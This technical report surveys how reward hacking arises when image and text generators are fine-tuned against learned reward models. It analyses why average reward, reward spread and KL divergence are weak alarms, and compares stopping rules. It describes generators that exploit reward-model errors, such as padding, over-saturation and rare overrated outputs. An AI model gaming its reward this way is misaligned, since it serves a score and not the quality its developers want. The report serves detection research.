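# Detecting reward hacking when image and text generators are fine-tuned on a reward

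## What reward hacking is and how generators are fine-tuned on a reward

Reward hacking is a training failure in which a model's score goes up while the quality of its work goes down. It affects image and text generators because developers have no formula for the qualities they want, such as attractiveness in a picture or helpfulness in an answer. Instead, they train a second model, the reward model, to predict human judgement as a score, and then adjust the generator until its outputs score highly. Where the reward model's predictions differ from what people think, training can push the generator towards outputs that score well but look or read badly.

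In this report, the generator is the image or text model being trained, which writers on reinforcement learning call the policy. The base model is a frozen copy of the generator from before fine-tuning. The training reward is the score that the developers optimise, which much of the literature calls the proxy reward. True quality is what the developers want, and careful human judgement is the closest measure of it. Reward hacking means that the training reward rises while true quality falls.

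### From prompt to update

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes a three-step recipe for text generators. Developers train a language model to follow instructions, collect human preferences to fit a reward model, and then optimise the language model against that reward model. The last step repeats in rounds. In each round, the training program draws a batch of prompts, the generator writes one or more answers to each, and the reward model gives every complete answer a single score. The program then updates the generator's weights to make high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. The next round uses other prompts and the updated generator, so after enough rounds the reward model is scoring text unlike anything its human annotators saw.

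Image generators go through the same loop, but producing a sample takes longer. Most are diffusion or flow-matching models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until a picture remains. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a sequence of decisions. At each step the generator has the prompt, the step number and the current noisy image, and its "action" is the next, slightly cleaner image. The reward is zero until the picture is finished, and the usual method spreads that final reward evenly over all the steps. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (Liu, He and Li, 2026) lists this as a weakness, because early steps settle the picture's layout and late steps its details.

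### Two ways to turn a score into an update

Policy-gradient methods need nothing from the reward model except its scores. They look at what the generator produced and shift probability towards the better samples. The two common ones are PPO (proximal policy optimisation) and GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). PPO trains an extra network to predict the reward it should expect, and asks whether a sample beat the prediction. GRPO drops the extra network. It draws a group of outputs for the same prompt and compares each with its siblings:

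advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

Three images with scores of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 get advantages of about −1.2, 0 and +1.2. Both methods also clip the update, so once the new generator's probability for an output differs from the old one's by more than a small fraction, moving it further in the favoured direction brings no gain.

GRPO was first used on text and had to be adapted for images. A flow-matching model normally follows a deterministic path from noise to picture, so its steps include no random choices for GRPO to reinforce. As Liu and colleagues explain, Flow-GRPO, the first successful adaptation, replaces the deterministic equation (an ODE) with a stochastic one (an SDE), so that each step includes a random draw.

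The other way is to backpropagate through the reward model. A reward model is usually a neural network, so the gradient of its score with respect to each pixel can be computed and carried back through the denoising steps to the generator's weights. ReFL and DRaFT both do this. DRaFT-K saves memory by backpropagating through only the last K denoising steps. This method is rarely an option for text generators, because choosing a word is a discrete step that has no gradient.

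The two families use different information, so they may fail differently. A policy-gradient update can only reinforce outputs that the generator sampled. Backpropagation follows the local slope of the reward model, even in directions that raise the score for reasons no person would endorse. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) repeats a hypothesis from earlier work on diffusion models that direct access to the gradient makes hacking easier, but its experiments all use reinforcement learning, so they don't test it. DRaFT-K might also damage texture and colour before composition, because it sends its gradient only through the late sampling steps, which mostly handle detail. Results from one family about how fast hacking sets in, what it looks like or which statistic reveals it therefore can't be assumed to hold for the other.

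### Fitting a reward model to preferences

People are better at saying which of two outputs they prefer than at giving either one a mark out of ten. Reward models therefore commonly learn from pairs. For a prompt x, an annotator sees outputs A and B and picks one. The Bradley-Terry formula turns the scores r of the two outputs into a probability that the annotator picks A:

P(A beats B | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x, A) − r(x, B))))

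Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a one-point lead gives 73%, and a two-point lead gives 88%. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula assigns to the annotator's choice. This loss is close to zero when that probability is near 100% and rises steeply as the probability approaches zero.

As Lambert notes, this loss depends only on the difference between the two scores. Both outputs answer the same prompt, so adding five points to the score of every output for just one prompt doesn't change the loss. The fitting procedure therefore doesn't ensure that a score of 0.8 on a portrait means the same as 0.8 on a street scene, although people who average scores over prompts treat them as the same.

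### The KL penalty

To stop the generator from wandering off towards strange high-scoring outputs, many developers subtract a penalty for distance from the base model. The measure of distance is the KL divergence from the generator to the base model. To compute it, one takes outputs from the generator, works out for each the logarithm of its probability under the generator divided by its probability under the base model, and averages. It is zero when the two distributions agree. The training objective becomes

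average training reward − β × KL(generator ‖ base model)

where β sets how much the distance costs. He and colleagues use the known solution of this objective to show what the penalty can and cannot do. At the optimum, the generator produces an output x with probability proportional to

(probability of x under the base model) × exp(training reward of x / β)

If the base model is equally likely to produce two images and one scores 0.1 higher, the optimised generator produces the higher-scoring image about 7.4 times as often as the other when β is 0.05, and 1.2 times as often when β is 0.5. If the higher-scoring image is the uglier one, the penalty shrinks the mistake but doesn't reverse it, because the penalty doesn't depend on whether the scores are right.

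According to He and colleagues, the penalty can also slow learning by dominating the objective as training proceeds, and it ties the generator to a suboptimal base model. Their method applies the penalty only to the small share of samples whose scores seem least reliable.

### Two examples and two definitions

Hong and colleagues trained the image generator Janus-Pro on one reward model at a time, including HPS, which predicts human aesthetic preference. When they trained on HPS, the HPS score and a separate aesthetic score rose, but scores for showing the right objects in the right arrangement fell. The pictures also took on glaring, over-saturated colours. Across all the reward settings, the researchers found warped tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and, in one case, a human body merged with a bear's head.

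The standard example of reward hacking in text generators is making answers longer. If a reward model scores longer answers higher regardless of content, a generator can raise its reward by padding its answers without making them more helpful. Lambert lists length bias among the unexpected difficulties of this kind of training.

Both cases fit the loose description of reward hacking. Under a formal definition that He and colleagues restate, a training reward is hackable relative to a base model if some generator that maximises the training reward has a lower average true reward than the base model. Applying this literally would require the true reward function, its average for both models, and a generator trained all the way to the maximum. In practice, observers have an unfinished checkpoint and some human ratings.

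The choice of baseline affects whether a generator counts as reward hacking. On WISE, a benchmark that combines consistency with the prompt, realism and aesthetics, Janus-Pro scored 0.278 before training on HPS and 0.359 after. Realism alone rose from 0.355 to 0.452. If WISE were the true reward, this generator would not meet the definition of reward hacking. Hong and colleagues use the term because the gains are narrow and the images contain visible faults, such as warped rackets, that the reward model does not penalise. That is a reasonable use of the term, but it does not imply that training made the generator worse.

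Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, define reward hacking for single images. For each prompt, they imagine the set of all acceptable images. The per-prompt reward bound for each reward model is the highest score any image in this set gets from that model. The acceptable minimum is the lowest human-perceived quality in the set. An image is reward-hacked if at least one of its scores is above the corresponding bound and its quality is below the minimum.

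This definition suits someone who inspects outputs one prompt at a time, since a generator can improve at portraits while getting worse at landscapes, and an average would mix the two. But applying it requires knowing the highest score among all acceptable images for a prompt, including images nobody has generated. Ba and colleagues estimate this bound from 50 samples per prompt. The highest score among 50 samples will usually fall short of the real bound, so a generator that has truly improved may well exceed the estimate. When a score does exceed it, a human (or some substitute for one) still has to judge the image. The definition also misses an image that became uglier while its score rose from poor to middling, because that score never crossed the bound.

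### Gold scores and proxy scores

The classic measurement of the gap between training reward and true quality comes from text. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) wanted to track true quality throughout optimisation, but this would have required far more human labels than they could afford. Instead, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters and defined its scores as true quality. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with the gold model and used these labels to train smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised text generators against the proxies while measuring the results with the gold model.

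They optimised in two ways. One was PPO. The other was best-of-n sampling, which leaves the generator untouched, draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. In both cases the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the optimised generator to the initial one, and with the initial generator's gold score set to zero, these curves fitted the gold scores:

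best-of-n: gold score = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × log d)

Here α is the early gain and β is the rate at which over-optimisation reduces it (this β is not the penalty weight above). The form of the best-of-n curve was chosen using data up to n = 1,000, and the curve then predicted results up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement-learning form probably fails very close to the starting point, where its slope would be infinite.

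The formulas show how much the definitions differ. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting level at d = α/β, twice as far out. For reinforcement learning, it returns to its starting level about 2.7 times as far out as the peak. Between those two points, the proxy score rises while true quality falls, which is reward hacking in the everyday sense, but the generator is still better than the base model. The definition in He and colleagues would apply only once the gold score falls below its starting level.

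Larger proxies trained on more comparisons gave better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. A generator with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at nearly the same KL divergence. Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n to reach similar results, so Gao and colleagues advise against using KL to compare amounts of optimisation across methods. Adding a KL penalty to PPO had much the same effect as stopping early and did not improve the gold score at a given KL divergence, though they warn that this may depend on their training settings.

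Their account of the amount of preference data was less tidy than the rest, and Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, take up that part. Let M be the number of comparisons behind the reward model and K the allowed KL divergence from the optimised generator to the base model. In their analysis the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

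√(the smaller of log M and K)

Suppose the true rewards of candidate answers follow a bell curve. The best of N random draws then beats the average by an amount that grows like √(log N). A set of M comparisons involves at most 2M different answers, so it cannot identify an answer better than the best of those. A divergence budget of K allows a choice among roughly e^K answers, so the smaller of 2M and e^K limits the gain.

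The KL budget should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Five hundred times as much data justifies about 6.2 more nats of divergence (the natural-log unit of KL), and raises √(log M) by only 40% if one starts from 600 comparisons. Unlike in the older picture, the safe distance from the base model depends on the amount of data used to train the reward model as well as on the optimiser. Someone who reuses a KL limit from another project is assuming that both projects' reward models were trained on similar amounts of data.

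The experiments support slow growth more strongly than they support the exact formula. Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy with noise-free labels, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward and log M explained 99.0%. With noisy labels, log M did slightly better for that proxy. For the larger proxies, √(log M) fitted better, and growth in proportion to M or √M fitted badly in every case. They tested best-of-n and a reweighting of already sampled answers, but did not train a generator. Like Gao and colleagues, they used a model in place of human judges, and neither paper covers images.

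### The set-up of Ba and colleagues

For images, the closest thing to a direct test of warning signs is in an appendix to Ba and colleagues' paper on a new training method. They fine-tune Stable Diffusion 3.5-Turbo, which generates an image in four denoising steps. They freeze its original weights and train small added matrices (a technique called LoRA) with DRaFT-K, sending the gradient back through the last two steps. The training prompts are 5,000 distinct texts from Pick-High, a subset of the Pick-a-Pic collection of human preferences between generated images.

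Four reward models supply the scores. CLIP and ICT score how well an image matches its prompt, while HPS and HP predict what people prefer. ICT and HP come from an earlier paper by Ying Ba and others, *Enhancing Reward Models for High-Quality Image Generation* (2025), so two of the four models are the group's own. Their scales differ a good deal, as the base model's average scores on a standard set of prompts show.

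| Reward model | What it scores | Average for the base model |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Similarity between the image and the text of the prompt | 0.337 |
| ICT | How far the image contains what the prompt describes | 0.897 |
| HPS | Predicted human preference, from a version of CLIP tuned on human choices | 0.286 |
| HP | Predicted human preference | 0.775 |

They train on each of the four reward models alone, on weighted sums of all four, and with their own method, which starts with all four and can drop some during training. The basic loss they analyse contains the rewards but no KL penalty. They repeat part of the comparison with ReFL, which also backpropagates through the reward model, so none of their results come from policy-gradient training.

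## Why the average reward, its spread and the KL divergence fail as alarms

Most people who fine-tune a generator on a reward watch three numbers: the average reward of recent outputs, the spread of those rewards, and a KL divergence. All three are easy to record. In their appendix, Ba and colleagues tested whether reward hacking disturbs any of them. For one prompt, they generated 50 images at every hundredth training step and scored them with all four of their reward models. Human experts judged from the images that reward hacking began at step 200 and that HPS caused it. Because the checks were 100 steps apart, the hacking could have started at any point after step 100.

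| Statistic | Reward model | Step 100 | Step 200 | Step 300 | Step 400 | Step 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | ICT | 0.7835 | 0.8329 | 0.8729 | 0.8580 | 0.8658 |
| Mean | CLIP | 0.2879 | 0.2673 | 0.2200 | 0.1917 | 0.1592 |
| Mean | HPS | 0.2556 | 0.2528 | 0.2448 | 0.2296 | 0.2238 |
| Mean | HP | 0.7792 | 0.7796 | 0.7802 | 0.7799 | 0.7804 |
| Standard deviation | ICT | 0.1241 | 0.1180 | 0.0815 | 0.0857 | 0.0859 |
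| Standard deviation | CLIP | 0.0426 | 0.0416 | 0.0316 | 0.0245 | 0.0229 |
| Standard deviation | HP | 0.0011 | 0.0012 | 0.0007 | 0.0009 | 0.0007 |
| KL divergence | ICT | 5.9638 | 13.8767 | 5.9029 | 8.0059 | 9.6320 |
| KL divergence | CLIP | 5.5351 | 19.4165 | 4.9825 | 13.1837 | 18.0620 |
| KL divergence | HPS | 9.1868 | 19.9770 | 5.3309 | 13.0917 | 19.5950 |
| KL divergence | HP | 4.8112 | 14.1934 | 6.2217 | 11.0483 | 11.3300 |

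The standard deviation of the HPS scores at step 200 was 0.0085. Ba and colleagues label all these numbers as percentage changes from the original model, but they are clearly raw values. The table has no check at step 0, so it has no base-model scores to compare them with.

### The average reward

The training reward can keep rising after true quality has peaked, as it did in the text experiments by Gao and colleagues. Looking for a suspicious rise in the average, the simplest way to use it, may therefore not show when quality starts to fall.

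Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) found the same thing with images in *Pref-GRPO*. They used Flow-GRPO to fine-tune FLUX.1-dev, an openly available image generator, on 5,000 prompts, drawing eight images per prompt. In one run the training reward was HPSv2, the preference model that Ba and colleagues call HPS. Its score kept rising while the images became severely over-saturated at around step 160. In another run the reward was UnifiedReward, a different model that scores images. Its score also rose while the images grew unnaturally dark.

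The mean HPS score on Ba and colleagues' test prompt fell at every check, from 0.2556 to 0.2238, a drop of 12%. A monitor that watched for a suspicious rise in HPS would never have gone off. The fall also casts doubt on the diagnosis of reward hacking, since a score that a generator is hacking should rise. Ba and colleagues do not say which rewards they used to train this generator. If they used all four with equal weights, the total for this prompt rose from 2.106 at step 100 to 2.133 at step 200, then fell to 2.029 at step 500. HPS may have risen on other prompts while it fell on this one. The run may also have simply broken down, which would be a training failure but not reward hacking in the usual sense.

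According to Ba and colleagues, neither the mean nor the standard deviation shows a clear abnormality at the point of collapse. This is fair for step 200, when HPS had lost only 1% since step 100 and CLIP 7%. It is harder to accept for the later checks, because CLIP, which scores how well the output matches the prompt, had lost 24% by step 300 and 45% by step 500. A fall that large deserves a look, whatever caused it. But someone who averaged the four reward models would have seen a drop of less than 4%, because ICT rose by 10% over the same period and HP barely moved.

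A common remedy is to track a held-out reward, the average score from a model not used in training. Results from Wang and colleagues cast doubt on this remedy. They scored their generators with several reward models and with three benchmarks (UniGenBench, GenEval and T2I-CompBench) that test whether a picture contains what the prompt asked for.

| Measure | FLUX.1-dev before training | Trained on HPSv2 | Trained on UnifiedReward |
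|---|---|---|---|
| UnifiedReward | 3.04 | 3.09 | 3.14 |
| PickScore | 22.42 | 22.62 | 22.88 |
| ImageReward | 1.27 | 1.34 | 1.38 |
| Aesthetic score | 6.13 | 6.20 | 6.31 |
| UniGenBench | 61.30 | 58.77 | 63.62 |
| GenEval | 62.92 | 59.31 | 67.28 |
| T2I-CompBench | 48.17 | 46.77 | 50.20 |

Training on HPSv2 raised all four reward-model averages, although Wang and colleagues describe the resulting pictures as over-saturated. The generator's UniGenBench score for following the requested style fell from 83.90 to 75.20, the largest fall within that benchmark, and its GenEval score for drawing the right number of objects fell from 71.56 to 62.81. So a benchmark that checks specific requirements can catch damage that general preference scores miss. But the generator trained on UnifiedReward improved on every measure in the table, even though its pictures drifted towards the dark style. The comparison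 would be weaker if the scored checkpoints were saved before the worst of the damage.

### The spread of the rewards

When the generator has only started to find a trick, a few outputs score far above the rest, so people expect the spread of the reward to grow. They also expect it to shrink if the generator settles on that trick, because its outputs become alike. Anyone who sets an alarm on the spread has to choose which of these changes should trigger it.

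In the test by Ba and colleagues, the standard deviation of the reward fell by 5% for ICT and 2% for CLIP between steps 100 and 200, and rose by 9% for HP. It then shrank by 31% for ICT, 24% for CLIP and 42% for HP by step 300, but by then the experts could already see the damage. The spread would also be expected to shrink if a generator had learned to draw a prompt reliably well. For CLIP, the standard deviation stayed between 13% and 16% of the mean throughout, so most of the shrinkage may just follow the falling mean.

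GRPO removes the size of the spread from the scores before using them to update the generator. Suppose four images for one prompt score 0.281, 0.282, 0.283 and 0.284, and four images for another prompt score 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. After GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, both groups get the same advantages of −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34. The first four images may be impossible to tell apart, but they influence the generator's weights as strongly as the second four.

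This matters because reward models make errors. A typical error of 0.002 would largely decide the order of the first group but hardly affect the order of the second. Random errors would mostly cancel over thousands of prompts, but a consistent bias would not. If a reward model gives saturated colours an extra 0.001, the more saturated images tend to win in every group of nearly equal images, and GRPO reinforces them at full strength.

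Wang and colleagues call this an "illusory advantage" and argue that it causes reward hacking. In their experiments, HPSv2's scores were more tightly clustered than UnifiedReward's, and the run trained on HPSv2 went wrong sooner. That fits their argument, but the two reward models also differ in many other ways.

Wang and colleagues replace the scores with comparisons. A separate model compares every pair of images in the group, and each image's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins. The generator trained this way reached 69.46 on UniGenBench and kept the visual style of the original. Because this method also introduced a new reward model, they ran a control that converted the old UnifiedReward scores into win rates. In the control, the drift toward dark images became much weaker, and the UniGenBench score rose from 63.62 to 64.32.

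The control suggests that win rates help, and the benefit may come from limiting the influence of outliers. Wang and colleagues say instead that win rates spread the rewards more widely and so prevent the amplification. This is doubtful because GRPO divides win rates by their standard deviation too. Four images with different scores have win rates of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, which become −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34, the same advantages that the evenly spaced scores gave. Win rates change the advantages only when the gaps between scores are uneven. With scores of 0.281, 0.282, 0.283 and 0.290, the top image gets an advantage of +1.70 from the raw scores and +1.34 from the win rates.

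In a GRPO run, the normalised advantages don't measure spread, because their standard deviation is 1 in every group whose scores differ at all. Comparing the raw spread within each group with the reward model's typical error is more informative. But a reward model that clusters its scores may do so from the first step. In that case, a small spread is a reason to worry about the choice of reward model, but it doesn't show when reward hacking began. None of this explains the numbers from Ba and colleagues, who did not use GRPO.

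### The KL values in the image test

KL is the only one of the three statistics that jumps at step 200 in the test by Ba and colleagues. Compared with step 100, it was 2.2 times as high for HPS, 2.3 times for ICT, 2.9 times for HP and 3.5 times for CLIP. Ba and colleagues accept that such a spike could signal reward hacking, but they object that all four values jump together, so the spike doesn't show which reward model is responsible. Their training method needs that information because it removes the reward model at fault. Someone who only needs to know when to stop a run could do without it.

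A more serious problem is that the values then fell while the images were still hacked. At step 300, the values for ICT, CLIP and HP were back near their step-100 levels, and the value for HPS was well below its step-100 level. An alarm set at 10 would have gone off for all four reward models at step 200, stopped at step 300, and gone off again for three of them at step 400.

It is also unclear what these numbers measure. Ba and colleagues describe them only as the KL divergence "from a reference distribution" and do not name the distribution or explain how they calculated the divergence. They report a separate value for each reward model, which suggests that they compared distributions of scores. A KL divergence from the generator to the base model would have been one number per check, whichever reward model scored the images. The reference could be the base model's scores on the same prompt.

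The pattern is odd whatever the reference was. The mean CLIP score fell steadily, so the scores' divergence from a fixed, roughly bell-shaped reference should not rise, fall and rise again. One possible reason is the small sample. Estimating a KL divergence from 50 scores usually means sorting them into bins, and the formula divides by zero wherever the reference has an empty bin. The program has to replace that zero with a small number, and the result can depend heavily on which number the programmer picks.

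The timing of the spike is also less certain than it looks, because of a possible labelling error. Ba and colleagues separately report statistics for three prompts at step 300. One of these is probably the same prompt as in the table above, since its mean scores are within 1% of the table's step-300 means for all four reward models. But its KL values, 8.00, 13.18, 13.09 and 11.04, are the table's step-400 values cut to two decimals, so at least one of the two sets seems to be labelled with the wrong step.

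Ba and colleagues conclude that "no reliable heuristic pattern emerges". Their data do rule out some specific rules as dependable, such as waiting for the hacked score to rise or for the spread to change by step 200. But a rule's reliability depends on how often it fires in runs that go wrong and how often it fires in runs that don't. One prompt from one run, with no healthy run for comparison, cannot establish either rate. CLIP fell at every check, but the table doesn't show whether it also falls when training goes well. They also did not test whether the changes exceed sampling noise, though 50 images per check would allow it. The data support a narrower conclusion, that in this run none of the three statistics gave a clear and lasting signal at the onset that also identified HPS.

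### The KL divergence of the generator

The KL divergence from the generator to the base model averages over outputs and depends only on how probable they are. People who limit it therefore can't safely assume that a small value means the outputs are still ordinary, or that a large value means the generator is producing outputs on which the reward model is unreliable.

Suppose there is an exploit, a kind of output that the reward model badly overrates. The base model produces it with probability q and the fine-tuned generator with probability a, and all other outputs keep their relative probabilities. Then

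KL(generator ‖ base model) = a × log(a/q) + (1 − a) × log((1 − a)/(1 − q))

If the exploit goes from a probability of 0.000001 to 0.01, the first term is 0.092 and the second is −0.010, so the KL divergence is about 0.08 nats. The exploit has become ten thousand times as common, but the divergence is less than half of what mild selection can produce, since best-of-n sampling with n = 2 produces up to 0.19 nats. If the exploit scores 100 points above a normal output, it also raises the average reward by one point. A check of 50 outputs would miss the exploit 61% of the time.

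A harmless change can raise the KL divergence far more than the exploit does. Suppose the base model opens one answer in a thousand with a particular polite phrase, and the fine-tuned generator opens every answer with it. The KL divergence is then at least log(1,000), or 6.9 nats, which is more than 80 times the amount the exploit produces.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that for some reward models no KL limit is tight enough to exclude this kind of failure. Their result depends on the tail of the reward distribution. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Formally, for every t > 0,

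e^(tx) × P(reward > x) → ∞ as x → ∞

The theorem assumes that the reward depends only on the finished text, and that the rewards of the base model's outputs are heavy-tailed with a finite mean. Then for any target M and any limit ε > 0, some generator has an average reward above M and a KL divergence from the base model below ε. If true quality is light-tailed, the heavy tail comes from the reward model's errors. In that case, as the KL divergence goes to zero, the average reward can grow without limit while true quality ends up no better than the base model's.

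The proof builds such a generator. Pick a high threshold s and raise the probability of outputs that score above s to c/s. Since each of them is worth more than s, together they add about c or more to the average reward. The cost is at most about

(c/s) × log((c/s) / P(reward > s))

If c = 1 and the tail follows a power law, with P(reward > s) = 1/s³, the KL divergence is about 0.013 nats at s = 1,000. At s = 1,000,000 it is about 0.00003 nats, though the gain in average reward is no smaller. If the tail is exponential, with P(reward > s) = e^(−s), the KL divergence stays close to 1 nat however large s gets. Kwa and colleagues also prove the general result that limiting the KL divergence limits the average reward when the reward distribution is light-tailed.

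The theorem shows that such generators exist, but it doesn't show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think the reward and the KL divergence would more likely both grow during ordinary training. A reward model that scores texts of limited length also has a maximum score, so its rewards cannot strictly be heavy-tailed, though they can behave that way over the range that matters.

Tests of two open reward models for text, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, mostly found no heavy tails in the rewards. The larger model's scores for 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat were close to a bell curve, while scores for random strings of tokens were more ambiguous. The best result from a search for token sequences with unusually high rewards had a log-probability of about −1,340 under the base model. Producing that sequence 1% of the time would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise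 the average reward by less than 0.03.

This exploit and the one in the worked example both appear in 1% of outputs, but one adds 13.35 nats to the KL divergence and the other adds 0.08. The difference comes entirely from how likely the base model was to produce each exploit. A KL alarm would therefore catch gibberish that the base model would never write, but miss flaws that the base model already has in a mild or rare form, such as padding or flattery. Policy-gradient training probably tends to produce the second kind, because it reinforces only sampled outputs.

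Light tails don't make the KL divergence a reliable alarm either. Kwa and colleagues prove that if errors and true quality are both light-tailed and independent of each other, and true quality has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty raises true quality without limit. Gao and colleagues did not find this, and Kwa and colleagues suspect that the independence assumption fails. Their example shows that a small violation is enough. True quality follows a bell curve, and the reward model is exact for very good and very bad outputs but noisy for middling ones. Although its errors average zero at every level of quality, the highest scores eventually go to middling outputs with large positive errors, and selecting harder stops improving quality.

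Many training programs adjust the penalty weight β automatically to keep the KL divergence near a target, so the KL curve stays flat whether or not the generator is hacking the reward. Kwa and colleagues suspect that capping the KL divergence this way may even make the hacking worse once the generator has found an exploit in a heavy-tailed reward. The generator can then gain more reward at the same KL divergence by making the exploit more extreme and letting the quality of its other outputs fall.

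### Stopping rules for text generators

If these statistics are poor alarms, does a monitor do any better than stopping every run early? *EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared several rules for companies that fine-tune many customers' text generators on shared hardware. Every run was simulated, with its loss and evaluation scores drawn from formulas rather than from training a generator.

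In the main comparison, 80% of the runs used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and the rest used other kinds of fine-tuning. In 60% of the RLHF runs, which counted as hacked, the evaluation score peaked between 55% and 75% of the way through and then fell, a shape based on the results of Gao and colleagues. In the other 40%, it rose to the end, apart from noise. The training loss levelled off at a similar point in both groups.

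One rule stopped every RLHF run at a fixed point, either 50% or 65% of the way through. A second rule stopped a run when its loss had improved by less than 2% over three checkpoints. EvalStop, which Zhang and colleagues propose, stopped a run after two consecutive drops in the evaluation score. Precision is the share of stopped runs that were hacked, and recall is the share of hacked runs that the rule stopped.

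| Stopping rule | Precision | Recall | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed point in the run | 57.1% | 100% | 64.5% |
| Loss plateau | 57.0% | 38.3% | 24.7% |
| Two drops in the evaluation score | 98.3% | 99.3% | 1.5% |

The loss rule had the same precision as stopping every RLHF run, so a run whose loss had levelled off was no more likely to be hacked than RLHF runs in general. The simulation guarantees roughly this result, because Zhang and colleagues gave hacked and healthy runs the same kind of loss curve.

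The fixed rule stops every RLHF run, so it should have stopped 100% of the healthy ones, not the 64.5% that Zhang and colleagues report. Their figure makes sense if the healthy runs include other kinds of fine-tuning, which the rule leaves alone. In that case, EvalStop's false-alarm rate among healthy RLHF runs alone could be a little over 2%, which is still low. Jobs also finished soonest under the fixed rule, so a company that measured only speed and wasted computing time would have chosen it, even though it cut off every healthy RLHF run.

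EvalStop's advantage depends on how noisy the evaluation is. When the noise had a standard deviation of 0.01, the rule made no mistakes. At 0.05, precision was 91.3%, recall 88.9% and the false-alarm rate 7.2%. At 0.12, they were 81.1%, 69.6% and 14.0%. Precision also depends on how common hacking is, and fell to 89.1% when only 20% of the RLHF runs were hacked.

Waiting for more evidence before stopping a run saves less computing time. The simulated platform evaluated RLHF runs after every 15% of training, so a run that peaked at 60% produced its second drop at 90%, when only 10% of training was left to save. Requiring three drops cut the number of stopped jobs from 93 to 57, and requiring four cut it to 2. Evaluating after every 5% of training saved 24% of the planned computing time, compared with 10% when evaluating after every 15%.

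Zhang and colleagues name the lack of real training records as the main gap in their work. The gap is large because they defined a hacked run as one whose evaluation score falls, then tested a rule that detects falling evaluation scores. Their simulation shows how well the rule works despite random noise, but not whether real reward hacking lowers the evaluation score, which depends on the evaluation used. For the generator that Wang and colleagues trained on HPSv2, the rule might have worked with the GenEval score, which ended lower than it started, but it might never have been triggered with PickScore or ImageReward, which both ended higher.

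## Differences between prompts and how they hide the signal

The average reward recorded during training can change because the generator has changed or because the prompts have. Most training programs draw new prompts at every step, so the average reflects both. This can mislead developers because Bradley-Terry fitting doesn't ensure that a given score means the same thing for every prompt.

### What preferences leave open

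Take a reward model r fitted with the Bradley-Terry formula, and make a second one by adding an amount c(x) that depends only on the prompt x:

r′(x, A) = r(x, A) + c(x)

For two outputs A and B that answer the same prompt,

r′(x, A) − r′(x, B) = r(x, A) + c(x) − r(x, B) − c(x) = r(x, A) − r(x, B)

The Bradley-Terry loss is therefore the same for both reward models, even if c(x) is a different random number for each prompt. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, proves the same result and concludes that a reward model is "not an absolute measurement device".

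Suppose one reward model scores two portraits at 0.8 and 0.7 and two street scenes at 0.5 and 0.4. Another gives the portraits the same scores but adds 0.4 to every street scene, so those two get 0.9 and 0.8. Preferences between images made from the same prompt can't show which model is right. But if the share of street scenes in a batch goes up, the average reward falls under the first model and rises under the second.

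These offsets have almost no effect on fine-tuning, which may be why people overlook them. GRPO subtracts the mean score of the outputs for the same prompt, which removes c(x). In backpropagation, c(x) adds nothing to the gradient because it doesn't depend on the pixels. Under a KL penalty, c(x) multiplies the optimal probability of every output for a prompt by the same factor, which cancels because the probabilities must add up to one. Developers could therefore train a generator successfully on a reward model with large offsets and not notice them. The offsets become a problem when someone averages the scores over a changing set of prompts.

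Real reward models are neural networks, so their offsets aren't random. *ResponseRank* (2025), a paper on measuring how strongly annotators prefer one answer to another, points out that neural networks tend to be smooth, so what they learn from one comparison carries over to similar items. This probably keeps the offsets of closely related prompts close together, but it gives less reason to trust a comparison between dissimilar prompts, such as a portrait and a street scene.

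The derivation applies to HPS, which was trained on human choices between images, but not to CLIP. CLIP was trained to match images with captions, which includes picking the right caption for a given image. An offset to one caption's scores would affect which caption is picked, so CLIP's training restricts the offsets. CLIP scores can still differ between prompts for other reasons. For example, an abstract prompt may have no image that matches it closely.

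### What comparisons across prompts can repair

Annotators could also compare answers to different prompts. The difference in scores would then include c(x₁) − c(x₂), so the offsets would change the loss unless they were the same for both prompts. Once a chain of such comparisons connects all the prompts, the only offset left undetermined is a constant shared by every prompt, which can't distort a trend.

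Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, recommend cross-prompt comparisons for a different reason: they produce better labels. Two answers that one language model gives to the same prompt are often about equally good, and annotators make mistakes on near ties. In a worked example with bell-shaped true rewards, annotators label 67.5% of same-prompt pairs correctly, and 84.3% if the variance of the true rewards is ten times as large. Sun and colleagues prove that random pairs from different prompts have larger reward gaps on average and get more accurate labels, if the rewards for each prompt have a symmetric distribution with one peak.

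They tested this with six language models and two datasets, using an existing reward model as the annotator. Reward models trained on 40,000 cross-prompt comparisons did better at best-of-n sampling than those trained on 40,000 same-prompt comparisons. The benefit was large when the two answers to each prompt were the middle-ranked pair out of ten, and it shrank when they were the best and worst of the ten. The answers in randomly drawn pairs differed about as little as those in the middle-ranked pairs, so the benefit should appear in ordinary practice.

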